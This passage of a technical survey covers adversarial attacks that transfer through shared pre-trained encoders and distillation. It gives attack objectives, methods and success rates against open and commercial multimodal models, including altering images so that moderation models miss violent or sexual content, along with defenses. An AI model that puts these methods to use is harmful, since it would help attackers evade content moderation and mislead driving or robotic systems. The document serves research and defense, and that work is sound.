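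Developers can reduce this conflict by locking their versions and using a tool that proposes updates. Some teams set a waiting period before they accept any new release, so that others have time to spot malicious code. According to PyPI, the update tools Dependabot and Renovate skip this waiting period by default for security fixes. They can skip it only if someone has labeled the release as a security fix, which may not happen when a maintainer just rebuilds a package with a newer version of a bundled library.

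Copied source code is the hardest to track and update. A file adapted from another project has no package name or version, so lock files do not record its origin and update tools cannot replace it. A bill of materials would not list it unless a developer added it by hand.

Even within a single project, maintainers can fix a flaw in one place and miss it in another. After three separate advisories, vLLM's maintainers added checks to the code that fetches images and audio from user-supplied addresses. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package*, the code for one newer model fetched such files directly, without those checks, and had the same kind of flaw "in a code path the patches missed". Maintainers who repair a flaw can look for such cases by searching for the unsafe pattern in their own code and in projects that have borrowed from it. Oligo similarly found the later ShadowMQ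 cases by examining other model servers after Meta had fixed its own.

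## Public pre-trained encoders reused in many products

An encoder without programming errors can still pass a weakness on to every product that uses it. Suppose a company builds a product that identifies crop diseases from photographs. It downloads a public encoder, adds a small classifier and trains the classifier on a few thousand labeled pictures. An attacker can download the same encoder, and several published attacks don't require knowing what the product does, which pictures the company used or how the classifier works.

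### Moving an image in the encoder's output

Let x be an image that has already gone through preprocessing. The attacker has the encoder e but not the final model h. An attacker who only wants the product to fail can look for a small change δ that moves the encoding as far as possible:

maximize ‖e(x + δ) − e(x)‖₂ subject to |δ| ≤ ε at every pixel.

An attacker who wants a particular result can choose another image t and bring the encoding close to that image's:

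minimize ‖e(x + δ) − e(t)‖₂ subject to the same limit.

Most of the experiments below set ε to 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. Both problems involve only e, so the attacker needs no labels and nothing from the final model, as in the attack on Whisper's encoder.

The second problem gives the attacker more control, because h receives only the encoding. Suppose h is linear and gives answer i a score of wᵢ · v + bᵢ for an encoding v. If the altered image's encoding is within a distance η of e(t), the gap between the scores of any two answers i and j differs from the gap for t by at most ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖η. If t's answer leads every other by at least 2 and ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ is at most 4, then for any η below 0.5 the product gives the altered image the same answer as t. The attacker chooses the image t rather than the label, so if t is a photograph of a spider, one product might label the altered image "pest" and another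 "no disease".

There is no such assurance for the first problem. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023) observed in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* that even a large change may only move an image around within its own class, which would leave the answer the same.

### Early attacks and the search for the right encoder

At the 2018 USENIX Security conference, Bolun Wang and colleagues presented an attack based on matching encodings. According to *Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning in the Wild* (2020), they optimized an image to mimic a target image's internal representation, whereas classical attacks had optimized for a target label. Researchers at the time called the public model the teacher and the product built on it the student, although no distillation took place. *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019) counted three strong attacks of this type, all of which assumed that the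 attacker had full access to the teacher but could only query the student.

To use such an attack, the attacker must know which encoder the product contains. Wang and colleagues also worked on identifying the encoder, and *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (2021) later treated identification as a separate attack. For each candidate encoder, the attacker can make an image whose encoding matches that of a very different picture, then submit both to the product. If the product repeatedly gives the same answer for both images in pairs made for one candidate, but not in pairs made for the others, it probably uses that encoder.

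### One pattern for every image

Ban and Dong followed in 2022 with pre-trained adversarial perturbations (PAP), a method that computes a single faint pattern an attacker can add to any image. The pattern increases the activity of the encoder's early layers, which change little during fine-tuning.

AdvEncoder, which Zhou, Hu and colleagues introduced a year later, trains a network to generate the pattern. The training pushes the encodings of altered images away from those of the originals and rewards changes to fine texture, which image networks rely on heavily. The attacker can use any collection of images and needs neither the encoder's training data nor the product's. AdvEncoder can produce a faint pattern over the whole image or a visible patch covering 3% of it.

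The researchers tested 14 training methods, each with one encoder trained on ImageNet and one on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. They built classifiers for four tasks on top of these encoders. The faint pattern's average success rate ranged from 61% to 88% depending on the encoder, and the patch averaged more than 90%. In a comparison on six ImageNet encoders, the faint pattern succeeded 53% to 62% of the time, while the three versions of PAP succeeded 25% to 54% of the time. An older universal attack reached 42% to 49% when the researchers gave it a classifier for the encoder's original training task, so AdvEncoder's advantage was moderate.

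These were easy targets by current standards. The encoders were small ResNet-18 networks that took 64-by-64-pixel images. On STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, the products built on the ImageNet encoders classified only 61% to 66% of ordinary images correctly.

AdvEncoder remained effective after the researchers fine-tuned every layer of one encoder, and after they pruned up to 70% of its parameters. In *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) later found that pruning weakened attacks only slightly until at least 60% of the parameters were gone, by which point the product's accuracy had dropped by nearly 30%. The team also tried 19 ways of degrading the input, including blur, noise and JPEG compression, and AdvEncoder succeeded more than 40% of the time against each of them, even at the highest strength.

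### Attacking the layers inside the encoder

An attacker who has the image in advance can compute a change specifically for it. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream Transfer Attack*, did this for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and keep a separate list of numbers, called a token, for each. Their method, DTA, makes the tokens at a chosen layer point in different directions from the original ones by minimizing

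the average over tokens of cos(eₖ(x), eₖ(x + δ)),

where eₖ is the output of layer k. The lower this average fell, the more often the altered image fooled a fine-tuned product. The attacker can therefore judge an attack in advance without querying the product.

The best layer to attack depends on how the encoder was trained. For MAE, which learns by reconstructing hidden parts of images, it was one of the first three of 12 layers. For DINO, which learns to give similar encodings to different views of the same image, it was one of layers 7 to 9. For AugReg, which trains on labeled images, it was one of the last two. DTA attacks the first layer and stops if the average cosine similarity falls below 0.25. Otherwise, it attacks the middle and later layers together, finds the four that changed most and repeats the attack on only those.

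This explains PAP's uneven results in the same tests. Against fully fine-tuned products, PAP's pattern succeeded 94.7% of the time on MAE encoders but only 34.4% on AugReg and 23.0% on DINO. DTA averaged 94.8% on MAE, 96.4% on AugReg and 88.1% on DINO.

DTA also works on products built for tasks other than image classification. It cut the accuracy of a program that locates objects from 51.5 to 35.6 on a standard 100-point scale, and the accuracy of one that outlines them from 48.1 to 15.5. PAP did almost as much damage here, probably because both programs used MAE encoders.

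### Choosing what the product sees

In May 2026, Lei, Yang and colleagues applied the matching approach to modern encoders in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*. They call their method the first targeted attack on pre-trained encoders, although Wang and colleagues had matched a target image's internal representation eight years earlier. The 2026 paper's contribution is a generator network that produces a different change for each image. The network is trained to bring the encodings of many images close to that of one "threat image" while keeping the changes small.

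Making a separate change for each image was essential. The generator, which did this, had an average success rate above 99.9% on all three tasks. When the researchers instead optimized one fixed pattern for all images, the average was between 9% and 76%, depending on the task.

The main experiment used ten ResNet-18 encoders trained on CIFAR-10. An attack counted as successful only if the product gave the altered image the same answer as the threat image. When the generator was trained on animal photographs, average success on the three tasks ranged from 95% to 99%. When it was trained on CIFAR-10 and the product classified animals, average success fell to 61%, and results for individual encoders ranged from 21% to 98%. The attacker therefore does not need the product's data, but similar images help.

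The tasks also resembled one another more than real products would. Each had ten classes, and all three included cats, dogs and horses. A test on CLIP, a larger public encoder trained on images and their captions, is better evidence that the attack works beyond small research models. The attack succeeded more than 97% of the time in eight of nine combinations of the attacker's data and the task, and 68% of the time in the ninth.

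Success was less predictable when the attacker had the wrong encoder. Changes made for an encoder trained with the SimCLR method worked 99.9% of the time on one other encoder but 19.6% of the time on another. Changes made for an encoder trained with another method, SwAV, worked between 3.6% and 93.3% of the time, depending on the target encoder. All these encoders had the same network design and training data, so an attacker who knows only those two things still has good reason to identify the exact encoder.

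### Frozen and retrained layers

Developers often adapt large encoders without changing the original weights. LoRA, for example, freezes them and adds the product of small trained matrices. AdaptFormer also freezes them and attaches small trainable modules. Both methods save computing and storage, but they keep the product's model closer to an attacker's copy of the public encoder than full fine-tuning would.

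Zheng and colleagues compared these methods with full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. The table gives success rates averaged over ten tasks and three encoders. NRDM is an older attack that distorts an encoder's internal features separately for each image.

| Attack (success rate, %) | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAP | 50.7 | 63.2 | 66.5 |
| NRDM | 82.5 | 85.8 | 92.5 |
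| DTA | 93.1 | 95.2 | 95.3 |

Full fine-tuning helped against every attack, but only slightly against the strongest. These figures count all wrong answers, including mistakes the product would have made on the original image, so they somewhat overstate the attacks' effect.

Some differences are also larger than the averages show. For products that read house numbers using a DINO encoder, DTA succeeded 90% of the time with AdaptFormer, 78% with LoRA and 37% with full fine-tuning. House numbers look quite unlike ImageNet photographs, so full fine-tuning may have changed the encoder more for this task than for most others.

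After fine-tuning, the targeted attack still succeeded at least 97.7% of the time on five of six encoders when the attacker used CIFAR-10 and the product used STL-10. On the sixth, it succeeded 70.7% of the time, down from 98.9% with the encoder frozen. Lei and colleagues explain that the encoders had already nearly converged, so fine-tuning mostly changed the classifier. Fine-tuning the public speech models for new languages also left most of their inherited weakness in place.

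Making only the classifier more robust does not solve the problem. Zhou, Li and colleagues trained the final layer on adversarial examples and left the encoder frozen. The AdvEncoder and PAP attacks still succeeded more than half the time on average, because most of the network was unchanged from the version the attacker knew.

### Changing the inherited encoder

Wang and colleagues proposed training the product so that its internal features move away from those of the public model. *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* similarly recommends changing the encoder considerably as the most effective way to prevent these attacks.

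An encoder trained to be far from the public model can still be vulnerable to attacks built on that model. Suppose training adds the same vector c to every encoding from the public encoder e, so that the new encoder is e′(x) = e(x) + c. However large c is, the distance between the encodings of any two images stays the same. If the attacker made images A and B match under e, they still match under e′, and a classifier trained on the new encodings will probably confuse them. To prevent this, training has to separate A from B, and the developer can check that only by attacking the new encoder.

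Large changes to an encoder can also destroy the features that make it useful. In one experiment, Zhou, Li and colleagues trained an encoder on adversarial examples at different learning rates, which control the size of each update. The product classified 77.8% of ordinary images correctly at a rate of 0.0001, 56.1% at 0.001 and 24.5% at 0.01.

Their defense, Gen-AF, therefore makes small changes in two stages. The first stage trains the whole product on adversarial examples, with a learning rate 50 times lower for the encoder than for the classifier. A penalty keeps the relative distances between images roughly as they were. The second stage measures how much each layer contributes to robustness, freezes the important layers and trains the least important 20% on ordinary images to regain accuracy.

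On STL-10, one pass through the training data took 20.9 seconds with Gen-AF and 60.9 with TRADES, a standard form of adversarial training. The effect on ordinary accuracy depended heavily on the encoder. Among encoders trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 82.0% to 82.1% for SimCLR but fell from 83.2% to 60.6% for BYOL.

The researchers also tried Gen-AF on two encoders that another team had backdoored for an earlier attack, BadEncoder. The secret pattern's success rate fell from 98.6% to 3.2% in a product that recognized traffic signs, and from 99.1% to 30.7% in one that read house numbers. This reduction matters to developers who cannot be sure where an encoder came from.

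Training against one attack may give little protection against another. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a product on images made with the PAP attack, and it then classified 97.9% of PAP images correctly but only 26.3% of DTA images. Training on DTA images instead raised accuracy on DTA images to 87.8%, with 90.5% on PAP images, but reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 97.7% to 90.5%.

The encoder's publisher can also make it more robust before releasing it. Zheng and colleagues tested products built on a public encoder trained on adversarial examples from the start. Every attack succeeded less than 30% of the time after full fine-tuning and less than 45% of the time with LoRA. A publisher who trains one robust encoder can protect many products, but developers who already use an older encoder have to replace it and retrain their classifiers.

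### Combining three encoders

In February 2026, Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, proposed ZePAD, which aims to add robustness without losing ordinary accuracy. It uses two different public encoders, both fine-tuned on adversarial examples, and a third that the developer trains privately on ordinary images from the product's own data. Each has its own classifier. If m is the highest probability that a classifier gives to any answer, its vote has a weight proportional to

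m · exp(3(m − 0.5)).

The designers expect the private encoder to be more confident on ordinary images and the other two to be more confident on attacked ones. The table compares defenses for an ImageNet encoder trained with SimCLR and used on STL-10. The last column shows the result under the most damaging of five attacks.

| Defense | Ordinary images correct (%) | Attacked images correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
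| TRADES | 50.8 | 50.4 |
| Gen-AF | 68.7 | 62.3 |
| ZePAD | 82.1 | 72.1 |

Lei, Yang and Zhang criticize Gen-AF for reducing ordinary accuracy from 82.0% to 68.7%, but these figures appear to come from encoders with different training data. In Gen-AF's own results, the ImageNet encoder scored 62.8% with ordinary training and 68.7% with Gen-AF.

ZePAD's accuracy gains are partly due to the private encoder, which learns directly from the product's images. On the house-number task, where the public encoders did badly, average accuracy rose from 66% to 95%. Where the public encoder already suited the task, ZePAD sometimes reduced accuracy, by as much as 6.3 percentage points, so "zero-sacrifice" fairly describes many of the results but not all.

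The product also has to run three encoders instead of one, which increased processing time by about 30% and memory use from 67 to 157 megabytes. Training also takes more computation. A developer with several products can reuse the robust encoders, but reuse weakens the protection. House-number products classified 87% of attacked images correctly when the robust encoders had trained on house numbers, but 59% when they had trained on CIFAR-10.

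Lei, Yang and Zhang also tested an attacker who knew both public encoders. Under the AdvEncoder attack, the defended system still classified 52% to 89% of images correctly, depending on the task, compared with 14% to 41% without the defense. They argue that real attackers would find it extremely difficult to learn which two encoders a product uses. Fingerprinting may make this easier than they suggest, though the attacker would have to identify the encoders from the combined vote.

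None of these tests used an adaptive attacker, which is a bigger gap in the evidence. The researchers ran existing attacks and did not redesign any to defeat three encoders at once. The published tests of the targeted attack, which Lei and Yang helped develop, do not include ZePAD either. Even without a redesign, raising the limit on image changes from 10 to 16 steps out of 255 cut average accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images from 79% to 58%.

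The voting rule has an obvious weakness against an adaptive attacker. Suppose two classifiers each give the right answer a probability of 0.6, while the third gives a wrong answer 0.95. The third receives about 69% of the total weight, so the wrong answer wins with a combined probability of at least 0.66. An attacker may therefore need to fool only one encoder, provided its classifier gives the wrong answer a high enough probability. With a plain average, the right answer would have a probability of at least 0.4 and could still win. In the researchers' own comparison, weighting by confidence raised accuracy on attacked images only from 75.8% to 77.7%, so a developer worried about adaptive attackers could drop the weighting and lose little accuracy on those images.

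## Commercial multimodal models attacked through public image encoders

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose which image encoders their multimodal models use, so an attacker cannot just download the right one. Researchers have nevertheless used only public encoders to alter photographs so that GPT, Claude and Gemini models describe a different scene from the one people see. The evidence mostly favors the explanation that these attacks work because separately trained encoders learn similar features, though some closed models may also contain a close relative of a public encoder.

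### CLIP and its relatives

Most of these attacks start from CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, which OpenAI trained together on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. Both encoders produce lists of numbers of the same length. Training pulls the lists for a picture and its own caption together and pushes those for mismatched pairs apart. For a batch of N pairs with image encodings vᵢ and caption encodings uᵢ, all scaled to length 1, the image half of the training loss is

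−(1/N) Σᵢ log [exp(vᵢ · uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(vᵢ · uⱼ / τ)],

where τ is a learned constant that controls how sharply the loss separates good matches from near misses. The other half does the same for captions. The loss falls when each picture is closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. Two photographs of cats on a bed therefore get similar encodings even if their colors and angles differ, because people caption them in similar ways.

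An encoder of this kind is a convenient way to give a language model image input. A typical open multimodal model consists of an image encoder, a language model, and a small network called a projector that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can process. Many well-known open models use CLIP or a similarly trained encoder, such as Google's SigLIP. According to *ADVEDM* (2025), driving and robotics systems built on such models usually leave the public encoder unchanged and fine-tune only the language model.

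### Building an image on several encoders

The attacker chooses a source photograph x, which people will see, and a target picture t, which the model should describe. With M public encoders e₁ to e_M, the attacker looks for a small change δ that will

maximize the average over m of cos(eₘ(c(x + δ)), eₘ(c′(t))), subject to |δ| ≤ 16 at every pixel,

where c and c′ crop a random part of the image and resize it. The limit of 16 is on a scale of 0 to 255. The attack typically takes 300 small steps, with new crops each time, and only then does the attacker send the finished image to the closed model.

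This extends the matching attack from the previous section to a model whose encoder the attacker doesn't know. An image that matches t on several encoders is less likely to depend on the quirks of any one of them. The random crops also stop it from depending on exact pixel positions, which the closed model's own resizing would probably disturb.

*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao et al., 2025) presents M-Attack, a method that uses three CLIP encoders. The paper's subtitle reports a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

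In February 2026, some of the same researchers described a weakness in the method in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues). They compared the gradients from successive crops and found them almost perpendicular, even when the crops overlapped heavily. A vision transformer's patches lie on a fixed grid, so moving the crop by a few pixels changes the content of every patch. Each step therefore pushed the image in a direction largely unrelated to the previous one.

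Their new version, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients from K crops at every step. If one crop's gradient has variance σ² and the average correlation between crops is ρ, the variance of the average is at most

σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) ρσ².

With ten crops and a correlation of 0.1, this comes to 0.19σ², less than a fifth of the original. The new version also moves the image toward a few other pictures like t, so that the image captures the general subject instead of one photograph's details.

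*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) introduced O-Attack, which compares images at several late layers of each encoder, whereas earlier attacks used only the last. It also uses text, pulling the image toward captions of the target and away from captions of the source. During optimization it randomly switches off parts of the encoders, which gives the attacker many slightly different surrogates from only three encoders.

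O-Attack also penalizes disagreement among the surrogates. It minimizes −μ + λσ², where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the match scores across encoders and crops, with one such term for images and another for text. Three match scores of 0.6 are therefore better than scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, which have the same average. Uneven scores are penalized because they suggest that the image has been fitted to one encoder. Averaged over six commercial models, O-Attack succeeded 81.4% of the time. The rate fell to 71.2% without the random switching and to 64.2% without the captions. With a single public encoder as the surrogate, it was still about 60%.

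### Results on closed models

The table gives Zhao and colleagues' results on 100 image pairs, with a limit of 16. The first three rows come from the February 2026 version of their paper and the others from an October revision.

| Target | M-Attack (%) | M-Attack-V2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83 | 97 |
| Claude 4 | 8 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40 | 60 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40 | 61 |
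| GPT-6 Luna | 24 | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85 | 97 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88 | 95 |
| Grok 4.7 | 95 | 98 |

A company's next model can be much harder or easier to attack than its last. GPT went from the easiest target to the hardest, while Claude went from the hardest to one of the easiest. The attacks used public CLIP encoders throughout. The companies may have changed the encoder, the image resolution or the training, but outsiders cannot tell which. The model that judged the answers also changed, which could account for some of the difference.

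Results from samples of 100 pairs are quite noisy. M-Attack-V2 succeeded 76% of the time against GPT-6 Luna in one comparison and 58% in another, with apparently the same settings. On 1,000 pairs, it succeeded 61% of the time on Luna, 53% on Astra and 52% on Sol. Adding two more surrogates, a small open multimodal model and the image encoder DINOv2, raised its success rate on the three GPT-6 models to 73–83% in the 100-pair test.

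Nie and colleagues tested ten models they class as frontier commercial models, although some have public weights. They used a stricter definition of success, so their figures are not directly comparable with those above. The last column shows their results with the permitted change halved.

| Target | M-Attack (%) | M-Attack-V2 (%) | O-Attack (%) | O-Attack, limit of 8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
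| GPT-5.4 | 29.1 | 46.5 | 77.2 | 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.8 | 76.4 | 81.6 | 40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 38.2 | 66.7 | 80.9 | 53 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.5 | 67.8 | 79.7 | 25 |

Across all ten models, the average success rate was 36.2% for M-Attack, 65.5% for M-Attack-V2 and 77.1% for O-Attack. M-Attack and O-Attack used the same three CLIP encoders, so better optimization alone more than doubled the success rate. Making one O-Attack image took about four minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

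### What counted as success

In both studies, the target model described the altered image and the target picture, and another language model scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 counted any score above 0.3 as a success, while Nie and colleagues required more than 0.5. In their instructions to the scoring model, a score between 0.3 and 0.5 means the descriptions share a general theme but are not very similar. Some of the attacks counted in the "over 90%" in M-Attack's subtitle may have scored in this range.

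Zhao and colleagues also checked the descriptions against keywords that people had written for each target picture. GPT-6 Astra's descriptions included at least a quarter of the keywords in 69% of cases and all of them in 20%. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figures were 99% and 48%.

In one O-Attack example, the source image showed a motorboat and the target image showed a field of sheep. GPT-5.4's description had three sheep peeking out of a trailer, while Claude's had them in a red truck with a Yamaha boat on top. The description from ByteDance's Seed 2.0 called the image a surreal edit. All three descriptions included the sheep, along with some trace of a vehicle or boat.

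The changes are also sometimes visible. Zhao and colleagues showed people 50 images, half of them altered, and asked which had been changed. At a limit of 16, participants identified 42% of the altered images and wrongly flagged 2% of the originals. At a limit of 8, they identified 27.4% and wrongly flagged 6.9%. They were looking for alterations, so a casual viewer would probably catch fewer. At a limit of 4, M-Attack-V2 succeeded at most 20% of the time on the GPT-6 models but reached 57% on Grok 4.7.

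### From a false description to a harmful action

Nie and colleagues altered violent, sexual, shocking and illegal images and asked models whether the images contained unsafe content. GPT-5.5's detection rate fell from 76.3% to 9.1%, and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. The models justified their answers with harmless descriptions, such as people walking near a wall. An attacker can therefore get a banned picture past a moderator just by making the model misdescribe it, even if the model applies its rules correctly to what it describes.

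Longer reasoning did not reliably help models resist the attacks. When GPT-5.5 reasoned at high effort, O-Attack's success rate rose from 64% to 70%. The language model has only the encoder's output to reason about, so with more reasoning it can produce a more coherent account of the false scene. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o3, which can zoom in on parts of an image, sometimes identified an area as suspicious but still gave an answer close to the attacker's target.

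An attack must be more precise to control what a system does. *ADVEDM* describes how an attacker with a copy of the system's encoder can attack models that drive cars or operate robot arms. Earlier attacks changed how the model perceived the whole scene. The altered scene clashed with the system's instructions, so the system often returned an error instead of a dangerous command. The new attacks add or remove a single object in what the model perceives and are designed to leave the rest unchanged.

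In tests on five open models, the strongest earlier attack succeeded 85.2% of the time but preserved only 11.3% of the rest of the scene. The new removal attack succeeded 76.8% of the time and preserved 66.7%. In driving tasks, the new method produced valid but wrong decisions more than 70% of the time. These results depend on having the right encoder, so they do not show that an attacker could have the same control over a closed model.

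### Image jailbreaks that did not transfer

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) had much less success with a different goal: finding images that would make a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. They worked with more than 40 open models and optimized each image through the entire model, from the pixels to the words of the answer.

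The attack images worked on the models used to build them but hardly ever on others, even when the attack used several models at once. The researchers found partial transfer only between models with the same starting weights and slightly different training data, or between different stages of one model's training. Sharing an image encoder or a language model made no noticeable difference.

The different goals can explain much of the conflict with M-Attack and its successors. A multimodal model can be written as h(e(p(x))), where h now stands for the projector and the language model. An image that imitates a photograph t has an encoding close to e(t). Every h has learned to describe ordinary photographs, so any model with the same or a similar encoder should describe something like t. A jailbreak image produces an encoding v for which one particular h gives a harmful answer. This v need not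 resemble the encoding of any real picture, so there is no reason to expect another h to respond to it the same way, even if the encoder is identical.

Gupta and colleagues developed their argument about rotated encodings partly to explain this failure. A jailbreak may depend on the coordinates that one model's projector and language model share, whereas every model that can describe photographs represents the idea of "sheep in a field".

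The studies also measure success differently. A description can count as a success if it gets the general subject right, while a jailbreak succeeds only if the model gives a harmful answer to the request despite its training to refuse. Schaeffer and colleagues also wanted one image to work for many requests, whereas M-Attack makes a new image for every target picture.

The negative result on image jailbreaks may not last. In the same study, transfer to a chosen target improved when the image was optimized against a larger group of models very similar to that target. The improvement from M-Attack to O-Attack also shows how much a better method can gain with the same surrogates. But O-Attack's success is not evidence that image jailbreaks now transfer, because the attack never had to change how a language model responds to a harmful request.

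### Is a shared encoder the cause?

Open models allow a more direct test because researchers know what they contain. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked models that match pictures with captions in *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks*. An attack counted as successful if the model's top match was wrong. Attacks built on CLIP ViT-B/16 succeeded about 84% of the time on CLIP ResNet101, but only 32% to 50% of the time on ALBEF, an open model from Salesforce.

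The attack works better on CLIP, even though the two CLIP models use different encoders with separate weights, one a transformer and the other a convolutional network. OpenAI trained both on the same data with the same method. ALBEF's image encoder has the same ViT-B/16 design as the surrogate, but its developers trained it differently. Similar training therefore seems to matter more here than similar design.

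Some of the gap also arises because some targets are easier to fool than others. The table adds results for attacks built on ALBEF and on TCL, a closely related model. The first figure in each cell is for finding a picture's caption, and the second is for finding the picture that matches a caption.

| Surrogate | Success on CLIP ResNet101 (%) | Success on ALBEF (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 83.5 / 84.7 | 32.0 / 49.9 |
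| ALBEF | 67.2 / 72.5 | Same model |
| TCL | 66.4 / 70.3 | 69.1 / 76.4 |

Even attacks built on ALBEF and TCL succeeded about 70% of the time on the CLIP target. Using a CLIP surrogate added 12 to 17 percentage points, much less than the gap between 84% and ALBEF's 32% to 50%. This fits the derivation by Demontis and colleagues, in which transfer also depends on the target's own sensitivity. A related surrogate added more for the ALBEF target, 26 to 37 points.

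These attacks also changed one word of the caption, which an attacker who only uploads a picture cannot do. Pixel values could change by at most 2 out of 255. When Shen and colleagues attacked TCL from CLIP ViT-B/16 with the image alone, the success rate fell from 34–53% to 14–19%. Changing only the caption worked 20–40% of the time. The 84% figure is useful for comparing surrogates but is weak evidence of how often an altered photograph would fool a closed model.

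In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) explain why a shared encoder may not be enough either. They point out that most earlier attacks of this kind assumed the target's encoder was the same as the surrogate's or very similar. To work more generally, an attack has to change the target encoder's output, and that change has to carry through the projector and the language model to alter the answer.

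They measured which parts of an image different models emphasize. They took the most important 20% of the image's patches for each model, then divided the number of patches that both models in a pair selected by the number that either selected. CLIP-L and SigLIP scored 0.156. CLIP-L and LLaVA, an open multimodal model, scored 0.112, although the version of LLaVA they studied contains a CLIP encoder of the same size. Two random selections would score about 0.11, since they would share 4% of the patches and together cover 36%. By this measure, LLaVA's language model evidently drew on different parts of the image from those its encoder emphasized.

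The overlap with LLaVA rose to 0.223 when the researchers selected the patches most relevant to a written description of the picture. Hiding these patches also removed more content from the model's captions than hiding random ones did. An attack that concentrated its changes on these patches transferred better than earlier encoder attacks, to both open and commercial models. The models shared a focus on the content a caption would mention, which they could have learned from any large collection of captioned images.

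Zhao and colleagues' choice of surrogates provides the most useful evidence about closed models. They built attacks on pairs of encoders, including a pair of DINOv2 models, which Meta trained on images without captions. The table gives success rates by their looser measure. Patch size is the width in pixels of the squares each encoder divides an image into.

| Surrogate pair | GPT-4o (%) | Claude 3.7 (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) |
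|---|---|---|---|
| Two DINOv2, patch size 14 | 91 | 5 | 81 |
| Two CLIP, patch size 14 | 94 | 6 | 92 |
| Two CLIP, patch size 16 | 96 | 16 | 91 |
| Two CLIP, patch size 32 | 79 | 70 | 59 |

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were vulnerable to attacks built on any of the four encoder pairs. Neither model is likely to contain all these encoders, so most of this transfer must come from similarities that the encoders learned separately. Only the pair with the largest patches worked well against Claude 3.7. Its encoder may be more closely related to the two in that pair, or Anthropic may have used large patches or a low resolution. The experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities, but it shows that a closed model's response to different surrogates can reveal something about its encoder.

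If a closed model contained one of the surrogate encoders unchanged, the attacker would know its encoder exactly, and a small change to the image should usually be enough. M-Attack-V2's low success on the GPT-6 models at a perturbation limit of 4 is therefore evidence that they do not contain any of its four CLIP encoders unchanged. The evidence is weak because the attack had to work on all four encoders at once, and the models' unknown preprocessing may have affected the result. Grok 4.7's vulnerability at the same limit could mean that its encoder is closer to CLIP or just easier to disturb.

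Researchers met the same difficulty with older image services. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) tested adversarial examples from many surrogates on commercial cloud services. No surrogate design was consistently best, and simpler surrogates did not always transfer better, although they usually had in experiments by Demontis and colleagues. Mao and colleagues concluded that "model similarity" was not a well-defined concept, so a surrogate that resembles the target in one respect may still be a poor choice.

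If learned similarity is the main cause, a company cannot protect itself just by training its own encoder or keeping its design secret. Ordinary preprocessing also offers little protection. Saving the altered images as JPEGs reduced M-Attack-V2's success rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 97% to 82% and barely changed it on GPT-4o or Claude 3.7. Zhao and colleagues reduced success to 6–8% by adding noise to each image and using an image generator to remove it. At that strength, however, the generator was close to redrawing the image, which could also erase details that an honest user wants the model to see.

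## Language models trained on the outputs of one teacher

Language models from different companies can share weaknesses because they learned from the same third model. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. DeepSeek, for example, used its R1 model to train versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. A student trained only on its teacher's text copies none of the teacher's weights, so any weakness that two such students inherit from their teacher is a learned similarity, like the one that seems to let altered photographs fool separately built image encoders.

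### Counting the attacks needed to break a group

In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) ask how many different attacks it takes to compromise a whole group of models. This differs from attack success rate, which measures how easily one model breaks, and transfer rate, which measures how often an attack that works on one model also works on others.

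Take a group of M models and a request that all of them should refuse. An attack x′ is an altered version of the request, within a fixed limit on the changes, and C(x′) is the set of models that give an unsafe answer to it. If the attacker wants to break at least a share 1 − δ of the group, the group's systemic adversarial robustness is

SAR equals |V|/M, where V is the smallest set for which the sets C(x′), over all x′ in V, together contain at least (1 − δ)M models.

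Here V is a collection of attacks and |V| is the number of attacks in it. A model counts as broken if any attack in V breaks it. The measure equals 1/M when a single attack reaches the target. It equals 1 when every model needs its own attack, and is defined as 1 when no collection reaches the target.

Suppose an attacker has three attacks on six models:

| Attack | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Model 6 |
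|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Breaks | Breaks | Breaks | Breaks | – | – |
| B | Breaks | Breaks | – | – | Breaks | – |
| C | – | – | Breaks | Breaks | – | Breaks |

Attacks B and C together break all six models, so the measure at full coverage is 2/6, or 0.33. An attacker who needs to break only four models can use A alone, which gives 1/6, or 0.17. In another group, breaking each model might require a separate attack. That group would score 1, even though the individual attack success rate would be 100% in both groups.

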